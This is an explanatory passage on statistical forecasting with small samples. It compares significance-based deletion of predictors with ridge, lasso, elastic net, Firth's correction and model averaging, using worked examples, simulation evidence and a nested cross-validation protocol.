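| 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

Ridge shrinks every estimate by a third, so the largest loses one point and the smallest loses 0.1. Lasso shrinks each by half a point, which sets the smallest to zero and removes a relatively small share of the largest. The significance test leaves large estimates unchanged. However, if chance in one election moves an estimate from 1.4 to 1.5, the test goes from dropping that predictor to keeping it, which changes the forecast by 1.5 points for a year when the predictor is one standard deviation above average. Ridge changes that forecast by 0.07 points and lasso by 0.1.

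Real predictors are correlated, but the pattern often holds. Tibshirani modeled the level of a prostate cancer marker with eight standardized predictors. Best subset selection and lasso both kept only tumor volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had reached the seminal vesicles. Least squares on all eight predictors gave these three coefficients of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.32. The refitted best subset gave 0.65, 0.25 and 0.28, while lasso gave 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16, each 0.13 to 0.16 below least squares.

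The two methods differ more in his logistic regression example, which models a spinal deformity in 83 patients. Backward elimination by AIC removed one of six terms and left the others almost unchanged. Lasso removed two and shrank the largest coefficient from −2.28 to −0.48.

### Why some shrinkage beats none

Hoerl and Kennard proved that there is always a positive ridge penalty that gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares. StatLect's *Ridge regression* credits Theobald (1974) and Farebrother (1976) with later proofs.

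The reason is easiest to see with one coefficient. Ridge divides the estimate by 1 + λ, which divides its variance by (1 + λ)². It also introduces a bias, because the average estimate is now too small by a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the true effect. In units of the least-squares variance σ²/n, the total error is

(1 + λ²ψ²)/(1 + λ)²

where ψ is the noncentrality from the last section. The table works this out for a predictor with ψ = 2.

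| λ | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.78 | 1.89 |

A little shrinkage lowers the variance immediately and adds very little squared bias, which depends on λ² and so is tiny when λ is small. The total error is lowest at λ = 1/ψ², where it equals ψ²/(1 + ψ²). That is always below both 1, the error from keeping the predictor at full size, and ψ², the error from deleting it. At ψ = 1, keeping and deleting the predictor both give an error of 1, while the best amount of shrinkage gives 0.5.

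Lasso gains less than ridge on a predictor like this. Subtracting a constant from a large estimate shifts it without reducing its scatter, so most of lasso's benefit comes from samples where the estimate is near zero. With ψ = 2 and normally distributed estimates, the best possible lasso penalty lowers the error by only about 1%, compared with 20% for ridge. The comparison changes when many of the predictors are useless.

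However, the best λ depends on ψ, and so on the true coefficient the forecaster is trying to estimate. Suppose the forecaster guesses that ψ is 1 and sets λ = 1. If the guess is right, the error halves. If ψ is really 3, the error is 2.5 times that of least squares. Helwig concludes from the theorem that shrinking the coefficients can always improve on least squares in expectation, but this is only true for someone who knows roughly how large the coefficients are. Hoerl and Kennard noted that choosing a better λ appears impossible without an upper limit on the size of the true coefficients, but argued that in practice there always is one. They thought a good λ was not difficult to find for any given dataset, which looks optimistic for a sample of 20. Cross-validation estimates λ from the data instead of relying on a guess, but that estimate also has error.

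### Penalties as prior beliefs

A penalty can also be read as a belief about the coefficients before seeing the data. Ridge gives the same answer as a Bayesian analysis in which each coefficient comes from a normal distribution centered on zero, with variance σ²/(nλ) in the scaling used here. In the election example σ²/n is 0.45, so λ = 0.5 implies a variance of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.95. The forecaster in effect believes that a one-standard-deviation change in a predictor probably moves the vote by less than a point, and has only about a one-in-twenty chance of moving it by more than 1.9 points. An estimate of 3.0 is surprising under that belief, and ridge pulls it down to 2.0.

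The lasso version replaces the normal distribution with a double-exponential one, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails, so it puts more probability on effects that are nearly zero or very large and less on those in between. With λ = 0.5, the average size of an effect under this distribution is 0.9 points.

In the Bayesian interpretation of lasso, the double-exponential prior gives zero probability to any coefficient being exactly zero, and so does the posterior distribution. Lasso produces zeros because it reports the single most probable set of coefficients, and the prior's sharp peak at zero often makes some of them exactly zero. Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression*, warn that a full Bayesian comparison of models might exclude different predictors. A lasso zero doesn't prove that a predictor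 is irrelevant, and neither does a large p-value.

If the penalty is treated as a prior on the coefficients, cross-validation uses the sample to choose the prior's width. A forecaster who knows something about the size of the effects could use that knowledge to set the width instead.

### Correlated predictors and the elastic net

Suppose growth and approval have a correlation of 0.9, and least squares gives them standardized coefficients of 2.5 and 0.5. The table shows how these coefficients change at λ = 1.

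| Method | Growth | Approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Ridge | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.97 |
| Lasso | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Elastic net (half and half) | 1.15 | 0.81 | 1.96 |

All three penalties shrink the sum by about the same amount, but they divide it differently. The data give a much more precise estimate of the sum of two correlated coefficients than of their difference, so ridge shrinks the difference much more than the sum, from 2.0 to 0.18, and the approval coefficient rises. Tibshirani saw the same effect in an example with two correlated predictors, and credited Jerome Friedman with the explanation that, for a given sum, equal coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For example, weights of 1 and 1 have a sum of squares of 2, compared with 4 for weights of 2 and 0.

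The sum of absolute values is 2 whether the two predictors share the weight or one carries it all, so the lasso penalty doesn't favor sharing. The choice depends on which predictor fits slightly better. On its own, growth has a coefficient of 2.95 and approval has 2.75. The gap of 0.2 is smaller than its standard error of 0.3, so chance variation in those 20 elections could easily have made lasso keep approval and drop growth. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that, for identical predictors, ridge gives both the same weight and lasso has no unique solution.

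How the weight is split between growth and approval matters for forecasting only when the two predictors diverge. If both are one standard deviation above average, ridge and lasso forecasts differ by 0.02 points. If growth is one standard deviation above average and approval one below, lasso adds 1.95 points to the incumbent's predicted share and ridge adds 0.18. It's hard to say which method is better because the data can't show which predictor voters respond to. Ridge hedges by spreading the weight across both, which seems sensible here.

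Elastic net mixes the two penalties:

λ × [α × (sum of absolute coefficients) + ((1 − α)/2) × (sum of squared coefficients)]

The elastic net is lasso when α = 1 and ridge when α = 0. For uncorrelated predictors, it subtracts λα from the size of the least-squares estimate, stopping at zero, and then divides by 1 + λ(1 − α). It can drop useless predictors while keeping correlated ones together. Zou and Hastie prove that the gap between two coefficients of the same sign shrinks towards zero as their predictors' correlation approaches 1.

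They also found that applying both penalties shrinks the coefficients twice, which adds bias without reducing the variance much, so they scaled the coefficients back up. The formula in the glmnet documentation omits this correction. The bigger problem for a small sample is that α is one more number to choose. The documentation suggests fixing it in advance or trying a few values, and fixing it is safer with 20 cases.

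### The lowest error or one standard error

Cross-validation gives an average error at each λ, and these averages are noisy. Some forecasters therefore calculate the standard error of the lowest average and choose the largest λ whose average is within one standard error of it. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), this one-standard-error rule comes from Breiman and colleagues' 1984 work on regression trees, where it helped them find simpler trees that forecast about as well.

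In one of the examples for glmnet, the lowest cross-validated squared error is 1.063, at λ = 0.076, with a standard error of 0.114. The one-standard-error rule picks the largest λ with an error below 1.177, which is λ = 0.145, with an error of 1.164. This nearly doubles the penalty but only reduces the lasso model from nine predictors to eight. The rule had a larger effect in a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), where it chose models half the size of those with the lowest error and behaved as if only about 23% of the data were available for training.

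The one-standard-error rule is for people who will accept slightly worse forecasts in exchange for a simpler model. For forecasting alone, the λ with the lowest error is the natural choice, especially in small samples. With 20 elections and normally distributed errors, the standard error of an average squared error is about √(2/20), or 32% of the average. If the best lasso model's error is 20% below that of forecasting the average vote every time, the rule selects the model with no predictors, because its error is within one standard error of the best. The forecaster would then discard a useful model because the sample is too small to prove it useful, as also happens with a strict significance test.

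People can miss this because glmnet uses the larger λ by default when forecasting from a cross-validated model, and the forecaster has to specify the λ with the lowest cross-validated error to use it instead. In the documentation's logistic example, a model trained on 70 cases had a deviance of 0.95 on the remaining 30 at the default λ and 0.86 at the λ with the lowest cross-validated error. One small test proves little, but the difference is in the expected direction.

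### One factor for all the coefficients

A simpler relative of ridge fits the ordinary model and multiplies all the coefficients by one number. This is uniform shrinkage. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, give the usual formula:

shrinkage factor = (χ² − df)/χ²

Here χ² is how much the predictors lower the deviance compared with an intercept-only model, and df is the number of candidate predictors, including any the forecaster tried and dropped.

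The model of civil war onset from the first section has 20 wars in 1,000 country-years. With only an intercept, its deviance is 196. If five predictors lower this to 176, χ² is 20 and the factor is (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75. If the forecaster began with 15 candidates and kept five, the factor is (20 − 15)/20 = 0.25, so the forecaster should trust the same final model much less. If χ² is below df, the factor is negative, which means the predictors fit no better than random numbers would on average.

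As calculated earlier, each useless predictor lowers the deviance by about 1 through chance, so the formula uses χ² − df to estimate the real part of the improvement. For uncorrelated predictors, the best single factor is Σψ²/(Σψ² + p), where p is the number of predictors, and the formula estimates this factor. Shrinking this way amounts to ridge with λ set by a formula instead of cross-validation.

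Multiplying the coefficients by the shrinkage factor also changes the average forecast, so the forecaster has to re-estimate the intercept afterwards to make the average probability match the observed rate, 2% in the war example. The forecaster can also estimate the factor by resampling, as in the last section's check on stability. This means repeating the whole fit on each new sample, including any selection of predictors, and using the resulting model to forecast the original cases. The shrinkage factor is the average calibration slope of these forecasts over a couple of hundred repetitions.

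### Separation and Firth's correction

In logistic regression, a small sample can leave the ordinary fit with no finite estimate for a coefficient. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 country-years had a peacekeeping mission and that all 20 wars began in the other 950. The fit keeps improving as the mission coefficient becomes more negative, because a forecast probability of exactly zero fits the 50 mission cases best. This is called partial separation. When separation is complete, the whole model fails in the same way.

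The infinite estimate rests on very little evidence, because even if missions had no effect, 50 country-years would pass without a war about a third of the time. The software usually prints the large negative number at which it stopped searching, along with an enormous standard error. The t-statistic is then close to zero, so a significance test based on it would drop the mission predictor, however strong its real effect might be.

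Ridge and lasso with any positive λ keep the mission coefficient finite, because the penalty grows without limit as the coefficient moves away from zero, while the gain in fit is limited. With the intercept held fixed, moving the coefficient from 0 to −2 lowers the deviance by about 1.8, and moving it from −2 to minus infinity lowers it by only another 0.3. The estimate depends on λ, and the data contain little information about the right λ when events are this rare.

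Firth's correction is a penalty with nothing to tune. It maximizes

log-likelihood + ½ × log of the determinant of the information matrix

The information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. As the coefficients grow towards infinity, the forecast probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the information falls towards zero. Its log then falls without limit, so the penalty pulls the coefficients back. Firth designed the correction to remove most of the small-sample bias in logistic coefficients, which tends to make them too large, and the shrinkage is a by-product. The correction is equivalent to using a Bayesian prior called the Jeffreys prior.

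With a single yes/no predictor, the correction amounts to adding half a war and half a peaceful year to each group. The forecast is then 0.5/51, or 1.0%, with a mission and 20.5/951, or 2.2%, without one. Given 50 peaceful years, 1.0% is a much more reasonable estimate than zero. The added half-wars also raise the average forecast slightly, to about 2.1% here, so Van Calster and colleagues re-estimate the intercept afterwards. In their simulations of medical risk models, they switched to Firth's correction whenever the ordinary fit showed signs of separation.

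Sekulovski and colleagues compared 28 methods in simulations based on 11 real datasets. On the datasets with separation, Firth's correction failed 29.7% of the time, and penalized methods, particularly lasso, gave the most stable results. Some of the datasets had more predictors than cases, so a forecaster with five predictors would probably see fewer failures.

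## Which remedy forecasts better for which pattern of effects

Whether deleting or shrinking gives better forecasts depends largely on how the true effects are spread across the predictors. Effects are sparse when a few predictors matter a lot and the rest do nothing, and dense when most predictors matter a little. With five predictors, we can calculate exactly how well each remedy forecasts under either pattern. The rest of the evidence comes from simulations, mostly of medical risk models.

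### Five predictors and three patterns

Take five standardized, uncorrelated predictors and measure every coefficient in standard errors. Each least-squares estimate then equals the predictor's noncentrality, ψ, plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Each remedy's score is the total expected squared error of the five coefficients. With 20 elections, the expected forecast error is

σ² × (1.05 + total/20)

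where the 0.05 comes from estimating the intercept. With no remedy, each coefficient has an expected squared error of 1, so the total is always 5.

For deletion, let c be the cut-off (1.96 for a 5% test), φ the normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The probability that a predictor fails the test is

q = Φ(c − ψ) − Φ(−c − ψ)

and the expected squared error of its coefficient is

ψ²q + (1 − q) + (c − ψ)φ(c − ψ) + (c + ψ)φ(c + ψ)

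The first term is the error from dropping the predictor, and the others add up to the noise in the estimates that pass the test. With a 5% test, the error is 0.28 for a useless predictor, 1.26 for one with ψ = 1 and 1.21 for one with ψ = 4.

For ridge, adding up the errors from the last section gives a total of

(5 + λ²Σψ²)/(1 + λ)²

This is lowest at λ = 5/Σψ², where it equals 5Σψ²/(Σψ² + 5).

Lasso moves each estimate towards zero by t standard errors. The expected squared error of one coefficient is

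1 + t² + (ψ² − 1 − t²)q − (t − ψ)φ(t + ψ) − (t + ψ)φ(t − ψ)

with q calculated as before but with t in place of c. There is no simple formula for the best t, so the table uses the value that a numerical search finds for each pattern.

| Rule | One strong effect (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Mixed effects (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | Five weak effects (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
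| Delete if it fails a 5% test | 2.32 | 6.20 | 6.28 |
| Delete if it fails a 16% test | 3.33 | 5.26 | 6.02 |
| Ridge, best possible λ | 3.81 | 3.68 | 2.50 |
| Lasso, best possible λ | 2.55 | 3.92 | 3.52 |
| One shrinkage factor, estimated from the data | 4.67 | 4.61 | 3.40 |

When one effect is strong and the rest are zero, the 5% test forecasts best. It removes each useless predictor 95% of the time and keeps the strong one 98% of the time. Ridge multiplies all five estimates by the same factor, 0.76 at the best λ, which is too small for the strong predictor and much too large for the others. Lasso forecasts almost as well as the test. At its best threshold, t = 0.86, it sets each useless coefficient to zero about 61% of the time but biases the strong one by 0.86.

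When all five effects are weak, the test does worse than both no remedy and forecasting the average vote every time, each of which gives a total of 5. A predictor with ψ = 1 passes a 5% test only 17% of the time, so the test usually drops it. When the predictor does pass, its estimate averages about two and a half times the true effect, as the section on deletion showed. Ridge halves every estimate, which is the best choice here.

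The mixed pattern may be the most realistic of the three. Here the 5% test has a higher error than keeping every predictor, even though two of the predictors are useless, which should favor deletion. The predictor with ψ = 2 alone contributes 2.44 to the error, because the test drops it about half the time.

The stakes are lopsided. With 20 elections, the best case for the 5% test gives a forecast error of 1.17σ², about 1% below lasso's 1.18σ². With five weak effects the test gives 1.36σ², which is 11% above lasso and 16% above ridge. (These figures treat the noise variance as known and use the large-sample cut-off of 1.96, which is slightly looser than the 2.14 that applies to 20 elections.)

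However, the rows for the best possible λ understate the error of the penalties, because a forecaster has to choose λ without knowing the true effects. The last row of the table instead estimates the shrinkage from the data. It uses the single factor from the last section, (χ² − df)/χ², where χ² is the sum of the five squared t-statistics and any negative factor is set to zero. With five weak effects the error is 3.40, compared with 2.50 for ridge at the best λ. With one strong effect it is 4.67 compared with 3.81, which removes most of ridge's gain. A λ from cross-validation has a similar problem, and it can vary a lot from one sample to the next. Deletion avoids this problem because the cut-off for a significance test is fixed in advance, so its lead in the sparse case is bigger than the best-λ rows suggest. Even so, the estimated factor gives a lower error than using no remedy in all three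 columns, while the 5% test does so in only one.

### Weak effects and few events

van Smeden and colleagues used their 4,032 medical scenarios to compare remedies as well as sample sizes. For each scenario they drew 5,000 training samples and fitted nine models to each one: ordinary logistic regression, Firth's correction, backward elimination at 5% and at 16% starting from either of those, a single shrinkage factor, ridge and lasso. They then scored every model on a new sample with about 5,000 events. The scenarios had 4, 8 or 12 predictors and between 3 and 50 events per variable. In some, all the predictors had equal effects, and in others up to half were pure noise.

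Backward elimination generally gave less accurate probabilities than keeping every predictor, even when half the predictors were noise. Some of the gap remained at 50 events per variable. Elimination did better at the 16% significance level than at the 5% level. Ridge had the lowest error and ranked patients by risk best. Lasso had the calibration slope closest to 1, while ridge's slopes were consistently above 1, so its forecasts were too close to the average risk. Firth's correction pushed the average forecast too high when events were rare.

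Elimination did badly in the study even though there was so much noise to remove. One of the study's designs has eight predictors, half of them noise, and 160 patients, half of whom have the event. If the model separates the two groups moderately well, each of the four real effects has a noncentrality of roughly 3. By the formula above, the total error is then about 8.9 with the 5% test, 7.4 with the 16% test, and 8.0 with all eight predictors kept. Since the 16% test gives a small gain here, its poor average must come mainly from scenarios with less noise or fewer events.

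In simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, doubling the number of candidate predictors at a fixed sample size raised the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities by about 92% for ordinary logistic regression, 93% for elimination at the 5% level, 60% for lasso and 40% for ridge. These estimates come from a regression of each method's error on the features of the simulated scenarios. By this measure, elimination gives essentially no protection against a long list of candidates, although such protection is the usual reason for using it.

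Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, studied even smaller samples. They fitted a ridge model with nine predictors to data on 128 penile cancer patients, 25 of whom had died. They then treated its coefficients as the truth and simulated new datasets with 3 or 5 events per variable. None of the true effects was exactly zero, though one was only −0.01. Backward elimination by AIC overfitted about as badly as the full model. The best methods included ridge, elastic net and a Bayesian method that shrinks small coefficients strongly towards zero and large ones less.

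The same researchers also tried the methods on real patient data. They fitted models of blood clot risk to 2,082 people with a heart muscle disease, 75 of whom had a clot within five years, and tested the models on 2,739 patients from other hospitals. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Method | Predictors kept | Calibration slope | Brier score |
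|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15 | 0.78 | 0.03396 |
| Backward elimination (AIC) | 8 | 0.85 | 0.03381 |
| Lasso | 12 | 1.23 | 0.03359 |
| Ridge | 15 | 1.27 | 0.03357 |

Forecasting the average risk for every patient would have scored about 0.0342. The full model improves on that by only 0.6%, elimination by 1.0% and ridge by 1.7%. These gains are small, as one would expect when so few people have the event. The slopes also show that ridge and lasso shrank the forecasts too much, making them too close to the average risk by about as much as the full model's were too extreme.

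In some very small samples, a strict test does better than a loose one. In *Comparison of Cox Model Methods in A Low-dimensional Setting with Few Events*, Ojeda, Müller and colleagues (2016) simulated heart patients using Cox regression, which models the time until an event. They used either nine predictors or those nine plus 55 genetic variants, with 2.5, 5 or 10 events per variable. Every predictor had some true effect. Elimination at the 5% level had a lower error than elimination at the 50% level, even though the 50% level keeps far more predictors. The noncentrality rule explains this if most of the effects were too weak to be worth estimating. Ridge, lasso and elastic net did better than the full model and both versions of elimination.

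The averages in this study cover different samples for different methods. With nine predictors and 2.5 events per variable, elimination at the 5% level kept no predictors in 64% of the samples, compared with 32% for lasso, and ridge shrank its forecasts to a constant in 10%. Ojeda and colleagues left such samples out of the averages because a calibration slope can't be calculated when all the forecasts are the same. The error for the 5% rule therefore comes from only 345 of the 1,000 samples, and ridge's from 903. It's hard to say which method this favored.

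Ojeda and colleagues also tried eliminating predictors and then fitting ridge to those that remained. This gave a lower error than elimination alone but a higher error than ridge on all the predictors. Shrinkage can correct the exaggerated coefficients of the predictors that a test keeps, but it can't restore the predictors that the test removed.

### Strong effects among noise

Deletion should look better when few predictors have an effect. Pavlou and colleagues tested this with seven independent predictors, only one of which had an effect, and about 21 events (3 per variable). They measured ranking with the C-statistic, the probability that a patient who has the event gets a higher forecast than one who doesn't. Elimination beat the full model, with a C-statistic of 0.781 against 0.768. Ridge also scored 0.768, elastic net scored 0.788, and the other penalties that can delete predictors,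 including lasso, scored between 0.788 and 0.794.

In the five-predictor example, though, the 5% test beat lasso in the sparse case. The significance level probably explains the difference from Pavlou and colleagues' simulation. They eliminated predictors by AIC, which is roughly a 16% test, and with that test the order in the example matches their simulation, with lasso first (2.55), deletion second (3.33) and ridge third (3.81).

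The typical gap between the forecast and the true probability was 9.1 percentage points for the full model, 7.5 for ridge, 5.2 for elastic net and 2.4 for the Bayesian method, which usually kept just one predictor in this scenario. Ridge is a poor choice when only one predictor has an effect, and Pavlou and colleagues recommend against it for sparse problems. They recommend against backward elimination in all four of their scenarios (no noise, some noise, sparse effects and correlated predictors). Elastic net is the only penalty in the ridge and lasso family that they recommend in all four.

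The case for deletion is stronger with more data. Kipruto and Sauerbrei, in *Evaluating Prediction Performance* (2025), simulated linear regressions with 15 predictors, seven with real effects, in samples of 100 or 400. Across 128 scenarios, they varied the correlations and the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explained (20% to 71%). For each scenario, they fitted the models to 2,000 samples and scored them on 100,000 new cases.

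With 100 cases or a weak signal, lasso forecast best, and backward elimination and the other classical methods did worst. With 400 cases, a strong signal and low correlations, elimination beat lasso. The main set of true coefficients in the simulations has one effect of 1.5, two of 1 and four of 0.5. If we ignore the correlations, then with 100 cases and 20% explained variance the noncentralities are about 3.3, 2.2 and 1.1, the range where dropping non-significant predictors harms forecasts most. With 400 cases and 71% explained variance, they range from about 7 to 20. A test almost never drops effects that large, so elimination finds nearly the right model, while lasso still subtracts a constant from large coefficients that need no shrinkage.

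The best significance level changes in the same way. Kipruto and Sauerbrei compared the AIC, which has a penalty of 2 per parameter, with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which has a penalty of ln(n). Using the BIC is equivalent to testing at about the 3.2% level with 100 cases and the 1.4% level with 400. It generally gave worse forecasts than the AIC in small samples, and better ones (except with lasso) when the data were plentiful and the signal strong. But when there were several small effects, the BIC gave worse forecasts even with plentiful data, because it dropped them.

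With 15 more noise predictors added, lasso still did best in samples of 100, and elimination was still worse than all the penalized methods. In samples of 400, elimination again won only when the signal was strong.

### Correlated predictors

Correlation between predictors worsens forecasts from deletion and, to a lesser extent, from lasso. In Kipruto and Sauerbrei's simulations with highly correlated predictors, elimination forecast worse than lasso at both sample sizes and at every signal strength. It also forecast worse than the three variants of lasso and garrote they tried, which shrink large coefficients less than ordinary lasso does.

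Pavlou and colleagues gave four of seven predictors real effects and pairwise correlations of 0.8. At 3 events per variable, the typical error in the predicted probabilities was 9.4 percentage points for the full model, 7.5 for lasso and 6.5 for ridge. Lasso kept all four correlated predictors in only 30% of samples, while elastic net did so in 64%. When the researchers set the correlation to zero, lasso kept all four in 68% of samples and forecast almost as well as ridge.

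For the election model, this favors ridge or elastic net, because growth and approval tend to move together and both probably matter. A forecaster with five predictors chosen for good reasons is closer to this case than to the one with a single real effect and six useless predictors.

### A comparison in which deletion did well

A large study by Sekulovski and colleagues seems to contradict much of this. They simulated 100 sets of yes/no outcomes for each of 11 real datasets, on subjects such as burns, heart disease and housing, and scored their 28 methods using five-fold cross-validation. The table gives Brier scores relative to a Bayesian benchmark method, so a score below 1 is better than the benchmark. The model averaging row shows the version that did best overall without separation.

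| Method | Brier score, no separation | Brier score, separation | Failure rate, separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0% |
| Deletion at p < 0.05 | 0.983 | 0.717 | 71% |
| Backward elimination | 1.000 | 1.346 | 14% |
| Lasso | 1.023 | 0.948 | 0% |
| Ridge | 1.055 | 1.058 | 0% |

Without separation, dropping predictors that were not significant at the 5% level gave forecasts 4% better than lasso, 7% better than ridge, and only about 1% worse than the best model averaging.

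The main problem is that the researchers built the true models in a way that favors deletion. For each dataset they ran a stepwise selection at the 5% level on the real outcomes, used the surviving coefficients as the true model, and set the rest to exactly zero. They kept a dataset only if this process dropped at least one predictor. Each true effect had therefore already passed roughly the same test that the deletion rule would later apply, on the same cases. In the simulations its noncentrality is at least about 1.75 (1.96, reduced a little because each fit uses only four fifths of the cases), and every other predictor has a noncentrality of zero. No predictor has a noncentrality near 1, where deletion loses most to ridge. Weak coefficients that survive a test also tend to be overestimated, which makes the simulated effects larger still. Building the true model from a ridge fit, as Pavlou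 and colleagues did, would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

The samples were also fairly large. Of the seven datasets that supplied results without separation, one has 19,020 cases and 10 predictors, another has 6,598 cases, and only one has fewer than 300. With that much data, shrinkage improves forecasts little, and any method that finds the right predictors does well.

The deletion rule is also not entirely clear. The paper lists three p-value methods, with a 5% cut-off, a 0.5% cut-off and no cut-off, and describes all three only as calls to R's standard function for logistic regression. The 5% rule may therefore be one-pass deletion, with or without refitting. The method without a cut-off has the same scores as forward selection on every measure. R's forward selection can only add predictors, so if it starts from the full model it returns that model unchanged. Both methods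 are therefore probably the full model with nothing deleted.

If that is right, the full model scored 1.021, slightly better than lasso and clearly better than ridge. That would be a poor result for shrinkage in large samples, where the penalties should do little harm. One possible reason is glmnet's default one-standard-error penalty, since the paper names only glmnet's cross-validation function for these methods and doesn't report which λ was used.

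Separation occurred in 463 of the 1,100 simulated datasets, and there the 5% rule had a failure rate of 71%, while lasso never failed. The rule failed on five of the seven datasets that produced any separation, so its score of 0.717, the best in the table, comes from only 28 simulated samples from the heart data and one from the housing data. Backward elimination failed less often but forecast much worse than lasso when it did run. Forecasters with few events are the most likely to run into separation, so they should put more weight on this result than on the 4% advantage in large samples.

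### Averaging over models

Model averaging did best in the comparison without separation, and it avoids the choice between keeping and deleting a predictor. The forecaster fits many or all of the possible models, 32 for five predictors, and averages their forecasts, giving more weight to the models that the data support. In the Bayesian version, each weight is the probability that the model is the right one, given the data and a prior. A simple approximation uses the BIC:

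weight of a model ∝ exp(−BIC/2)

Suppose the only question is whether inflation belongs in the election model, and the models with and without it are equally likely in advance. With 20 elections, adding inflation lowers the deviance by about 20 × ln(1 + t²/14), where t is its t-statistic, but raises the BIC penalty by ln(20), or 3.0. The table shows the weight on the model with inflation, which is also the factor by which averaging the two models multiplies the inflation coefficient.

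| t-statistic for inflation | Weight on the model with inflation | Factor under a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 0.97 | 1 |

Averaging thus shrinks weak predictors a lot and strong ones very little, without an abrupt jump at the cut-off. Unlike ridge, it can leave one large coefficient almost unchanged while shrinking four small ones, which suits the sparse pattern in the five-predictor example.

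Most versions also shrink the coefficients inside each model. A common choice is the g-prior, which centers the coefficients on zero and gives them a variance g times that of the least-squares estimates. For a linear model, this multiplies every coefficient by g/(1 + g). The factor is 0.95 when g equals the number of cases, 20 here, and 0.82 when g equals its square root. Some versions estimate g from the data, which brings back a milder form of the tuning problem.

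The best evidence for model averaging in linear regression comes from *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty* (Porwal and Raftery, 2022), which tested 21 methods on simulations based on 14 real datasets. Three versions of averaging did best across all the tasks, which included forecasting, estimating coefficients and giving prediction intervals. One set g to the square root of the sample size, and the other two estimated it. For all three, averaging did better on every measure than using only the most probable model.

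For point forecasts alone, however, lasso was about as good as the best averaging methods. It usually kept at least twice as many predictors as they did, so a forecaster who wants a short list would have a reason to prefer averaging.

The study's 21 methods included neither deletion by p-value nor ridge, so it gives no direct evidence on either. It also used as its true model the largest one in which every predictor was significant at the 5% level, so it shares the tilt towards sparse effects. Its datasets are very different from one with 20 elections and five predictors. The four smallest had more predictors than cases, and the next smallest had 330 cases and 44 predictors.

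Averaging is also less robust than lasso when a logistic regression has separation. In the study by Sekulovski and colleagues, the averaging method that did best without separation still forecast fairly well under separation, but its typical coefficient error was about 130 times lasso's. Only one of the averaging methods they tested, which estimates g separately for each model, gave accurate coefficients in both settings. Its forecasts under separation were clearly worse than lasso's, with a relative Brier score of 1.495.

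## Comparing the candidates on held-out data

Which method forecasts better depends on the true effects, which the forecaster can't observe. The forecaster can instead build every candidate model on some of the cases and compare their forecasts on the rest. The held-out cases have to be kept out of every step of model building, which is easy to get wrong. Even when the comparison is done correctly, it's often impossible to tell which of two reasonably good models forecasts better in a small sample.

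### The protocol

For the election model, the comparison goes like this:

1. List the candidates before seeing any scores. A reasonable list is the average past vote (the intercept-only model), least squares on all five predictors, backward elimination at a fixed significance level, ridge, and lasso.
2. Leave out one or more elections.
3. Build every candidate on the remaining elections, repeating each step that uses the outcomes, including the elimination and the tuning of λ.
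4. Forecast the omitted elections with every candidate and record the score of each forecast.
5. Repeat until every election has been left out once, then compare the candidates election by election.
6. Refit the chosen candidate on all 20 elections.

This is nested cross-validation, because the cross-validation that picks λ runs inside each training part. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea back to the statistician Mervyn Stone. It is fast for a small regression. Leaving out one election at a time, with ten-fold tuning inside, takes 20 × 11 = 220 lasso fits over the λ grid, which a laptop finishes in seconds.

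Backward elimination may keep growth and approval in one round and growth and inflation in the next. The selection can vary this way because the score measures the performance of the elimination rule, not of any one list of predictors. The comparison includes the intercept-only model because all the other candidates may perform worse than it.

The cross-validation score estimates a rule's average error over the training sets the forecaster might have had. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for least squares with normal noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the predictor values. So if bad luck in these 20 elections has produced a poor growth coefficient, cross-validation can't detect it. This matters less for choosing between deletion and shrinkage, since that is a choice between rules for fitting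 models.

### Choosing the predictors before splitting

The most damaging mistake is to choose the predictors on all the data and cross-validate only the final regression. Suppose a forecaster collects 30 predictors that have nothing to do with elections, keeps the one most correlated with the vote, and then cross-validates the regression by leaving out one election at a time. With 20 elections, the best of the 30 typically has a correlation of about 0.5 with the vote by chance. The model's leave-one-out error is about a sixth lower than the error from forecasting the average vote, but on new elections its error is more than a quarter higher than that baseline.

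The score is too good because each omitted election helped to pick the predictor, even though it played no part in fitting the coefficient. If the forecaster repeats the search inside each training part, the omitted election has no influence on the choice, and the model scores worse than the average vote. The problem is smaller with fewer candidates, but the best of five useless predictors still appears to forecast about 2% better than the average vote when it actually forecasts about 14% worse.

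Some genetics studies are more extreme, with thousands of predictors and fewer than 100 patients. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a reanalysis by Ambroise and McLachlan of studies that had selected genes using all the data. Leave-one-out error was close to zero, but error on properly held-out patients was 15% to 20% higher. In one dataset, the leave-one-out error could reach zero even after the researchers had scrambled the patients' diagnoses.

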